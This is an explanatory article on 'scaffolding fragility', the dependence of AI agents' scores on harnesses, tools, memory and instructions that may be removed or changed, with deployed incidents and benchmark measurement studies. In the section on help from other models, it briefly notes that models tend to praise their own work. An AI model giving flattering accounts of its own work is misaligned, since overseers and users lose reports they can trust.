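# Scaffolding fragility: AI systems whose performance depends on support that may be removed

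## What a scaffold is and how support can be lost

Scaffolding fragility is the dependence of an AI system's performance on surrounding software that may later fail, change or disappear. Such a system is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself, the model cannot open a file or run a command, and it keeps no record of earlier conversations. Developers therefore surround it with software that does these things, instructions on how to work, and rules for when to stop. The scaffold is everything around the model that helps it do a task. A support is a part of the scaffold that someone could remove or change separately, such as a search tool.

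Developers usually test a model inside its scaffold and publish the resulting score. A coding assistant that completes 80% of its test tasks this way might complete 78% or 20% when its search tool is down, and readers can't tell which from the published score.

Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. The model supplies language, reasoning and proposals for action. The harness determines what the model observes, which actions it may take, where long-term records are kept, and how the system detects and repairs mistakes. On this view, a success rate is a property of the pair, and attributing it to M alone is shorthand.

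### The agent loop

A model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the request. From this prompt, the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action. In this case, it outputs a tool call to run a command that prints the README.

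The scaffold runs the command, since the model can only write it. It then adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and the command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which generates the next action. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers who build on Claude models, explains that the scaffold has to resend past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. Codex also sends the full history each time. The model's information about its own situation therefore comes only from the latest prompt and its training. If a paragraph drops out of the prompt, the model has no sign that it is missing.

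The prompt also has a maximum size, called the context window. Long tasks exceed it, so the scaffold must eventually shorten the history, and how it does so matters a good deal.

### The kinds of support

Tools are the most visible support. In late 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, then a record, with only a command line and a text editor. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 human-checked programming problems, drawn from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects and graded by tests that the model does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because many of the hardest problems have faulty tests and leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. Comparing one model with and without a support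 is safer than ranking models on this benchmark, because the same faulty problems affect both scores. Memorised solutions could still hide some of a model's dependence on tools, since a model that remembers a fix has less need of tools to find it.

Retrieval brings outside information into the prompt, from the web or from a store of documents. It matters greatly on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions that call for web browsing, reasoning and reading many types of files. *GAIA* (2023) sorts the questions into three levels, from those that take at most one tool and five steps to those that may take any number of tools and steps. A retrieval tool may reach less than its name suggests. In the sample configuration that Bolin prints, the web search tool has external web access switched off.

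Memory and context management determine what information the model keeps when a task outgrows the context window. One method is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Another is a folder where the model can save notes and read them later. Anthropic reports that such a folder raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60.4% to 67.2% on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. The folder's value depends on what the model writes there. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, an older Claude model had filled 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, a newer Claude model had ten organised files, which included lessons from its own failures, and had earned three gym badges.

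Instructions and skill documents tell the model how to do a task. A skill document is a guide to one type of work. The scaffold shows the model a short description of each guide, and the model opens the full text when it needs it. Written rules are central to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company policy and the grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The benchmark now covers airline, retail and telecom tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, points out that no agent can solve some of the benchmark's tasks, even after revisions.

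Current models also write out private reasoning before they act. The scaffold controls how much they may reason (the reasoning budget) and whether earlier reasoning stays in the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, scored by how efficiently the player acts compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching to compaction together raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gives no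 separate score for each change.

Control logic is the part of the scaffold that determines what happens next, including when to plan, retry or check. It can be very simple. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) used a short script that restarts the conversation whenever the model stops before the task is over. When Rodionov changed one instruction so that the model would stop and report difficulties more readily, mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points across four configurations. In another test, the script, instead of the model, controlled whether to restart a lost game. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built specially for the benchmark. The model had already received the rule for restarting in its text, so support can evidently help even when it adds no information.

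The last kind of support is help from other models or from people. An engineer at Anthropic built a system for writing whole applications in which one model plans, another writes the code, and a third clicks through the running program and sends back a list of faults. The engineer used a separate checker because models tend to praise their own work. People help when the scaffold requires a user to confirm an action that is hard to reverse. In the telecom tasks of tau-bench, the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

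### Where the word comes from

This sense of "scaffolding" comes from research on how children learn. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) used the word for the help a tutor gives a child with a wooden pyramid puzzle that the child can't yet finish alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) stresses that such help is temporary. The tutor keeps judging what the child can manage and does less as the child improves, which later writers called "fading". Pea treats fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. If the support never fades, he considers the ability to belong to the person and the tools together, and calls this "distributed intelligence" instead.

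By that standard most AI scaffolds are misnamed, because they ship with the product and stay. The closest they come to fading is when a new model is released and engineers find that it no longer needs some part of the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic had the scaffold clear the window and start again with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so an engineer removed the resets. It is uncertain how much of the scaffold later models will make unnecessary. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using results from a public leaderboard, consider that stronger models might build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now.

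In the original idea of scaffolding, a tutor steps back and finds out each time what the child can do alone. A permanent scaffold is not normally removed, so the first trial without a given support may come on the day it breaks. Pea's argument also implies a limit to what such trials can show, because some activities do not exist without their tools, and it makes no sense to ask how well a person does them unaided. For example, a coding agent that has no means of changing a file will fail every task that requires an edit, whatever the model. Trials are informative when they remove a support that the model could in principle replace or work around.

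### Four kinds of loss

Support can be lost in different ways, with or without any sign to the model. A model that receives a sign can try another approach or report the problem.

Removal takes the support away entirely. If a developer deletes the search tool from the tool list, the list still shows the model which tools remain, but not that one was removed. If the tool stays on the list but the service behind it has stopped working, the first call will normally return an error that reveals the loss. Stored reasoning can disappear without any notice. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such case from 2026, in which a bug in the coding product Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier thinking.

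Degradation leaves the support in place but makes it worse. For example, a search service may return fewer pages, or an operator may lower the reasoning budget to save time. The model usually gets no notice, because the tool's description stays the same. A short list of results looks the same whether the search engine is failing or little has been written on the subject.

Alteration changes how a support behaves without clearly making it better or worse, as when someone rewrites an instruction or a tool begins to expect its input in a different form. If the change happens before a session starts, the model receives the new version with no sign that it has changed. If it happens during a session, the scaffold can notify the model. Codex, for example, adds a message with the new values when the working directory or permissions change, and leaves the earlier text alone. Bolin explains that this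 is largely to save computation. Providers can reuse their computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so adding to the end requires less new computation than editing the beginning.

Saving money happens to keep the model informed here, but it can have the opposite effect with the tool list. Outside services can change the tools they offer during a conversation, and telling the model about a change means altering the expensive part of the prompt. A scaffold that skips the update to save money leaves the model working from an old list.

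Substitution replaces the support with something else, such as a different search provider or a cheaper model as checker. The model has no information about the change unless the description it is given changes too. Sometimes the entire scaffold is replaced. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, now runs models in two scaffolds. Its standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it chooses, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best scores as 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second. An agent moved from one to the other would treat the new arrangement as normal.

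The boundaries between these kinds of loss are not sharp. An engineer who switches to a worse search provider has made a substitution, which the user experiences as a degradation.

### Drop and retention

Two numbers describe the size of a loss. The drop is the success rate with full support minus the success rate with reduced support, in percentage points. Retention is the success rate with reduced support divided by the success rate with full support. For a system that falls from 80% to 60%:

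drop = 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points

retention = 60 / 80 = 0.75

The drop in points and retention can give quite different impressions. In OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3, adding stored reasoning and compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Removing them would mean a drop of 25 points, not much more than in the first example, but retention of only 0.35. (These scores measure efficiency, not success rates, but the arithmetic is the same.) Taking the memory folder away from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would mean a drop of 6.8 points and retention of 0.90. Retention becomes unreliable when the starting score is low, since a fall from 4% to 2% gives retention of 0.5 from a difference of only two tasks in a hundred.

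A drop can also be negative, with retention above 1, when the support hindered the system. Gundlach and colleagues found models that did worse in a scaffold that helped others.

Anyone who has to rely on the system needs to see the success rates alongside both numbers. When the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, the system keeps three quarters of its successes, but its failures double from 20 tasks in a hundred to 40.

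## Support lost or changed in deployed systems

In March and April 2026, three changes to the scaffold of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, made its work worse, though the models stayed the same. Anthropic later traced the decline to these changes, which also affected two related products. They did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call the same models directly, so the fault lay in the scaffold.

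### Three changes to Claude Code

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Claude Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, some users had found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss worth accepting. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent. Anthropic had announced the change in a dialog box, and it now added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, it restored the higher default.

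The second change contained a bug. Providers store the reusable computation for a prompt only for a while, so when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code had to pay for the whole prompt again. From 26 March, it was supposed to shorten the prompt by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, it repeated the deletion at every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step was lost. The model still had a record of its actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also prevented the reuse of computation, so a change meant to cut costs probably raised them. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than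 expected.

This code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One was a test of message handling that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

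The third change came on 16 April with Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing individual lines of the instructions and measuring the effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A drop that small is easy to miss, because two runs of an identical system on a few hundred tasks can differ by a point or two by chance.

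The lower effort was a degradation, the missing reasoning was a removal, and the word limit was an alteration, but users experienced all three as one vague decline, partly because of when each change was active. Between 26 March and 7 April, an Opus 4.6 user could have had reduced effort, missing reasoning, or both, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and could not reproduce the problems.

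OpenAI had investigated similar complaints the previous autumn, after users felt that Codex had declined around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large cause but several smaller ones, including compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Compaction could therefore do more harm overall as its use grew, even if nobody had broken anything. The team also found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes to the instructions over the previous two months had done no measurable harm.

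Both companies had relied partly on their employees to notice problems, but many employees at each were using a different setup from the public's. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup during the investigation. Anthropic promised to move a larger share of its staff, and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions.

### How often scaffolds change

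These episodes came to light because users complained. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ordinary updates by changing only the scaffold and holding the model fixed. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, a model from the family the agent was built for. They ran the model on their own server so that no provider could alter it midway. Every release attempted the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty. Each problem had a ten-minute limit and two attempts, for 3,500 attempts in all.

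The releases solved 30.5% of the problems on average, ranging from 23% to 39%. Later releases did not do significantly better than earlier ones (the rank correlation between release order and success was 0.208, p = 0.231), and one of the earliest had the highest score.

Costs did rise, from about 391,000 tokens per problem in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them.) Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe this increase of roughly 70% as nearly a doubling. They suggest two causes that compound each other. The opening prompt had grown by about 8%, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. Because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn, each extra turn uses more tokens than the one before.

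It is harder to say how much the success rate really moved from one release to the next. The two attempts at a problem had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, and the paper concludes from this that the swings between releases came from the scaffold and not from chance. That goes too far. The attempts disagreed 12.3% of the time, and half of that figure is the average variance of a single attempt. With 100 attempts per release, the standard deviation of a release's score from chance alone is

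√(0.123 / 2 / 100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

If all 35 releases were identical, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 10 points. The observed gap was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but a five-point difference between any two could easily be due to chance.

The flat trend may also understate what the developers achieved. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model before launch, and if Alibaba does the same, a fixed model will miss some of the benefit. The ten-minute limit may also have cut off more attempts in later releases, which took more turns. Costs don't have to rise with each release, either. When Tibo's team tested successive versions of Codex, an improvement to its file-editing tool reduced token use by about 10% without changing performance.

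The study has stronger evidence about what developers check before a release. Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how many coding problems the agent could solve or how many tokens it used. One update rewrote the search tools and changed how the model received their output. It passed every test, although token use rose sharply and the success rate did not change.

Such updates are frequent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source coding scaffolds and found rates from 1.5 a week for OpenHands CLI to 18 a week for OpenCode, with Codex at 12.4. Microsoft's code editor VS Code had 0.8 a week over the same period. The high counts seem to include many preview builds that ordinary users never install. Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but only about 43 were stable versions, or roughly three every two weeks. Even at that rate, a published score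 can be out of date within a month. Most of these tools update themselves or prompt the user to update, so people can move to a new scaffold without deciding to.

### Retired services

Developers can decide when to change their own code, but not when another company changes or closes a search engine or database that their system uses. The company may warn them before closing it.

Microsoft's Bing Search APIs were a popular source of web results for other companies' software, partly because Google did not offer its results in this way (Neowin, *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs*, 2025). On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would retire the APIs on 11 August (PPC Land, 2025). It warned that it would shut down existing installations completely, and its documentation confirms that the APIs were retired on that date. However, Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025)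 mentions reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access.

Microsoft recommended a replacement called Grounding with Bing Search, which was 40% to 483% more expensive, according to PPC Land. The old service returned search results to the developer's own program, so the developer could choose what to show a model. The new one is part of Microsoft's platform for AI agents and supplies web data while a model is writing its response. Developers who switched therefore could not assume that scores measured with the old search tool still applied.

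OpenAI's Assistants API was closer to a complete scaffold that customers rented. It stored an assistant's instructions and list of tools, kept the conversations on OpenAI's servers, and handled much of the loop between model and tools. OpenAI (2025) gave developers a year's notice before the service closed on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains that the customer's own code now has to run the tool loop, shorten the history and retry after errors. Moving to the new service therefore made developers responsible for control logic that OpenAI had maintained. Developers who had not saved their users' conversations can no longer retrieve them through the old service.

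The migration guide suggested turning each assistant into a "prompt", a stored set of instructions and settings. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire prompts too. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned closures, set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for prompts, Agent Builder and the Evals platform, which developers used to test their systems. A company that relied on all three stood to lose its stored instructions and its tool for building agents on the same day as its means of measuring the effect. Existing tests were to become read-only a month earlier.

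OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. The same notice periods apply when a model is part of a scaffold, such as one that checks another model's work. When OpenAI retired codex-mini-latest in February 2026, it also stopped supporting an older command-running tool that worked only with that model.

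Even when developers get long notice of a change, the people who use their products may not. OpenWidget, which offered website owners an assistant built on the Assistants API, decided not to support OpenAI's new system. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told customers that the assistant would stop on 25 August and that they would lose access to its chat history through OpenWidget. Customers were offered only a different product, not a replacement scaffold. The notice is dated 19 August, six days before the closure, though customers may have heard earlier.

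### Outages

Outages leave no time to try a replacement, and some remove one support while the model keeps running. On 23 May 2024, Bing failed around the world for about five hours. Search Engine Land's *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage* reports that web search in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot failed with it. OpenAI's incident notice, *ChatGPT's ability to search the internet is being affected*, concerned only search, and SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024) described ChatGPT's outage as partial.

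The same support has failed for other reasons. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) traces about 35 minutes of search errors on 9 July 2025 to a faulty code change on a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also handled some live traffic. On 11 August 2025, ChatGPT search had trouble again for about six hours. OpenAI's *Partial Search Outage for ChatGPT Users* (2025) records that searches first produced errors and then mostly worked again, but slowly. Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs on the same day, but OpenAI gives no cause, and the timing may be a coincidence.

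Less visible supports fail too. In another incident, while investigating unusually slow compaction, OpenAI found that a configuration error had slowed Codex. A user might well have noticed the delay without knowing that compaction existed.

Larger outages can take down whole products through services that their users have never heard of. On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other and erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes failures that spread from there for more than 14 hours. TechSpot (2025) reported that the AI search company Perplexity went down and that its chief executive blamed AWS. A month later, an outage hit Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's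 websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about five and a half hours. During that time, an agent running elsewhere would still have had a working browser, but many of the pages it tried to open would have returned errors.

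The AWS outage shows how a backup can fail. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass a certain account system whenever that system did not respond. During the outage the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate customers.

Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), an independent tracker, counted between 22 and 40 incidents a month at OpenAI from April to October 2026. The count is only a rough guide, because it mixes brief slowdowns with real failures and covers many separate products. One entry, from 27 July, records that ChatGPT could not generate images for more than six hours.

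The companies' notices report error rates, delays and hours of downtime for these events. These figures show how long a support was missing, but the notices don't include the success rate for tasks that people kept attempting without it, which is needed to calculate the drop in performance.

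## Why a supported score does not reveal the unsupported one

Before a support fails, the operator has usually measured only the success rate with full support. The operator can infer very little from that rate about the success rate without the support.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer, the program or rule that grades the result. A published score is the value of S for one combination of the three. If c₀ is the full scaffold and c₁ is the same scaffold with something removed, then

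drop = S(m, c₀, j) − S(m, c₁, j)

and a test with full support measures only the first term. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of the available kind would leave the answer open.

Suppose models A and B both solve 80% of a set of tasks with a search tool. Without the tool, A solves 72% and B solves 15%. A's score drops by 8 points, a retention of 0.90, while B's drops by 65 points, a retention of 0.19. Perhaps A knows most of the answers and searches only to check them, while B copies whatever the search returns. Someone who sees only the 80% scores has no reason to prefer A.

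### What one score leaves open

With no assumptions, the success rate without the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If removing a support never helps, the rate cannot exceed the 80% achieved with the tool, but it could still be 0%. That worst case matters most to someone who has to rely on the system.

The assumption that more support is always better may also be false. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, using each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. The react scaffold has the model write out its reasoning before every action, and the act scaffold omits that step. All three models did better with act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67% of the tasks with act and 53% with react, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% and 47%, and GPT-4o solved 67% and 40%. GPT-4o tied for first place with act but came last with react. This is weak evidence against the assumption,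 since the gaps are only two to four tasks, and rerunning one model with the same scaffold changed its score by two tasks.

Records of individual runs can sometimes raise the lower bound. If the model never used the search tool in 50 of its 80 successes, it would probably succeed on those tasks without the tool, and the range would narrow to 50–80%. This works only for supports that the model calls explicitly. General instructions affect every step, so the records can't show what would have happened without them.

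Adding more test tasks does not solve the problem. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that hold the same correct map of six places and use the same method to find routes. They give the same answer to every question about the map. Each then receives a full report of the connections in a new environment. One system builds a new map from the report, while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no number of questions about the first map could have revealed.

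Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, derive a similar limit for rankings of models. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of a benchmark's ranking cannot exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and σ²_MA is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. Only testing in more scaffolds can shrink the second term. With the scaffolds actually used, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by about 0.10 at most.

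Hardy and colleagues also found that the benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model in a fixed scaffold, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. The reliability for ranking the models themselves was 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard that ranks the tested systems reliably can therefore be a poor guide to how the same models would rank in other scaffolds.

### A benchmark in which the scaffold did the work

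Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to collect trade records from a simulated online service that supplies them one page at a time. The service is designed to repeat records, mix in rows of totals and return temporary errors. The agent should fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and totals, and submit the clean records with a description and a log of its work.

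In the original scaffold, ordinary code did nearly all of the work. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, deleted duplicates and totals, and assembled and submitted the result. The model only made a few choices, such as which query to run. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model averaged 96.8.

Other models' scores were further apart. GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama-3.3-70B averaged 89.3, both below the script. Most of the difference seems to come from one of the ten tasks, in which the service got harder as the agent progressed. Scores on that task differed by up to 79 points, enough to change an average by about 8.

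A separate flaw was that the scorer never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked the submission's format and whether the records matched the agent's own description of them. A set of invented records that Zhang and colleagues submitted scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648. Such scorers seem to be uncommon, since six of the nine benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined, including tau-bench, mainly check the outcome of the work.

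Zhang and colleagues defined three levels of scaffolding to find out what the models themselves contributed. At L0, the original level, code makes all the important decisions. At L1, code handles the paging and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip a page after an error. At L2, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

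They also replaced the scorer with one that compares the submission with the correct records. It uses a standard measure called F₁, which combines precision p (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall r (the share of correct records that the agent submitted):

F₁ = 2pr / (p + r)

An agent that submits no wrong records but misses a third of the correct ones scores 0.80.

With both changes, the average scores of eight models over five tasks, with ten runs each, ranged from 0.974 to 0.000. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.943), GPT-5 (0.930) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.924). GPT-4o averaged 0.805, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on every run. The weakest models date from 2024, so the spread does not reliably show how much current models differ.

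The average scores also didn't show some of the risk. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same average, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787.

### Why the scaffold and scorer had to change together

Two things changed at once when the scores went from near ties to a wide spread. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues ran each of seven models on the task with duplicate records five times at L0 and five times at L2, and graded every submission with both scorers.

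At L0, all seven models submitted identical files, so correcting the scorer raised every score from 98.7 to 100 out of 100 but did not distinguish the models. The table shows how many points each model lost between L0 and L2.

| Model | Drop under the original scorer | Drop when checked against the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 0 |
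| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7 | 100 |

Changing the scaffold without changing the scorer did separate the models, but it mismeasured how much each one lost. Under the original scorer, GPT-5 lost 22 points when it had to do the work itself, even though its records were still perfect. Llama appeared to lose 46 points but had actually lost all 100.

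The last column is a real version of the example with models A and B. Seven models had the same score with full support. Without it, four kept that score, one dropped 60 points and two dropped to zero.

Zhang and colleagues state the general point in two propositions. The first assumes that the scaffold makes every important decision and that the scorer grades a submission only on its form and on the agent's description of it. Any two models that fill in the blanks equally well then receive the same score, so readers can't identify any property of the models from the leaderboard. The L0 results suggest that the scaffold condition is enough by itself, since the ties remained when the scorer used the correct records.

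The second proposition covers the opposite case, in which the model makes every important decision and the scorer always gives better work a higher score. Two models that face the same sequence of faults can then score differently only if they behave differently.

Most scaffolds fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues propose checking whether the model makes the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test. If it doesn't, the developers should either let the model make those decisions or describe the score as a result for the whole system. Readers often can't make this check. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* examined public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems and found that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools and materials.

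Even a score that meets the second proposition's conditions applies only to the scaffold tested. The L2 results, for example, don't show how a model would do if code still handled the paging but no longer retried after errors.

### What the lowest level of support also tests

At L2, the model has to write out every record it submits, so the test measures copying as well as judgement. Llama could fetch the data, and at L1 it collected about 83% of the records, the same as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At L2 it submitted an empty file, so its score of zero does not show that it made bad decisions about errors or duplicates.

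On one task, no model could succeed because copying the 750 records took roughly 40,000 tokens, and the test allowed only 6,000 or 12,000 tokens of output, depending on the model. No model averaged more than 0.13, and Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their main results. L1 removed the copying but still did not distinguish the models, because the only decision they controlled was whether to skip a page, and none of them did so in 120 runs.

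GPT-4o's failures had a more specific cause. On the task with duplicates, it scored either 1 or 0, so Zhang and colleagues examined 30 further runs. In every run, the model began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service returned an error with the same suggestion to retry that it gave for temporary faults. In 14 runs, the model eventually tried page 1 and submitted a perfect set of records. In the other 16, it kept requesting page 0, gave up, and submitted an empty file with an accurate log. In the original scaffold, code handled the paging, so this weakness did not affect the score.

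### Supports that extend an ability and supports that replace one

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. They use the term "capability contortions" for using strengths in one area to make up for such gaps. For example, a very long context window can stand in for long-term memory if the developer puts all the relevant material into the prompt each time, and a search tool can stand in for reliable recall of what the model learned in training. They argue that these workarounds hide the underlying weakness and make the system look more generally capable than it is.

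Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that some supports extend an ability, which he calls "compensation", while others replace a missing ability, which he calls "contortion". He illustrates the idea with invented scores for two hypothetical systems that both get 80% on an information retrieval test. The first keeps the relevant text in its context window, and its score falls to 45% when the window is smaller and to 20% when the text is removed. The second looks up information in a database, and its score falls to 70% when part of the database is corrupt and to 65% when the database is switched off.

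He proposes testing each system with full, degraded and no support. If the score falls by less than 20 points at each step, the support compensates. If it falls by more than 30 points at the first step, or collapses almost completely at the second, the support is a contortion. He also proposes an index of how stable a system's abilities remain. He bases his standard on how people use notebooks and calculators, which make them more capable, though they can manage less efficiently without them.

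Both systems score 80% with full support, so an evaluator can find out which is fragile only by removing the support and measuring the drop. Used this way, the label "fragile" can't predict the drop, because it is applied only after the drop has been measured.

Reynolds makes one prediction that could be more useful. He expects systems that remain stable when their database is partly corrupt to lose less than 10 points when it is switched off completely, and unstable systems to lose more than 30. If this were true, a mild test could warn of a severe loss. He says he would be wrong if unstable systems lost little or stable ones collapsed. He has no data yet, and the thresholds are rough. His own example of a compensating system loses 15 points, which is over the 10-point limit he predicts.

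### Whether failure shows that an ability is missing

Reynolds draws the stronger conclusion from such tests that a system scoring 90% with contorted supports and 45% without them has demonstrated only 45% capability, and that the rest is dependence on the scaffold. This assumes that unsupported performance is the true measure of a system's ability.

That assumption faces a serious objection. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance, what the system does on a given occasion. A student may fail to solve a problem in their head and then solve it at once with pen and paper. Taking away the paper removes a condition for using the student's mathematical ability, not the ability itself. Similarly, a wire not connected to a battery carries no current, but it is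 still a conductor. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) uses this example to explain what philosophers call a disposition, a property that appears only under certain conditions.

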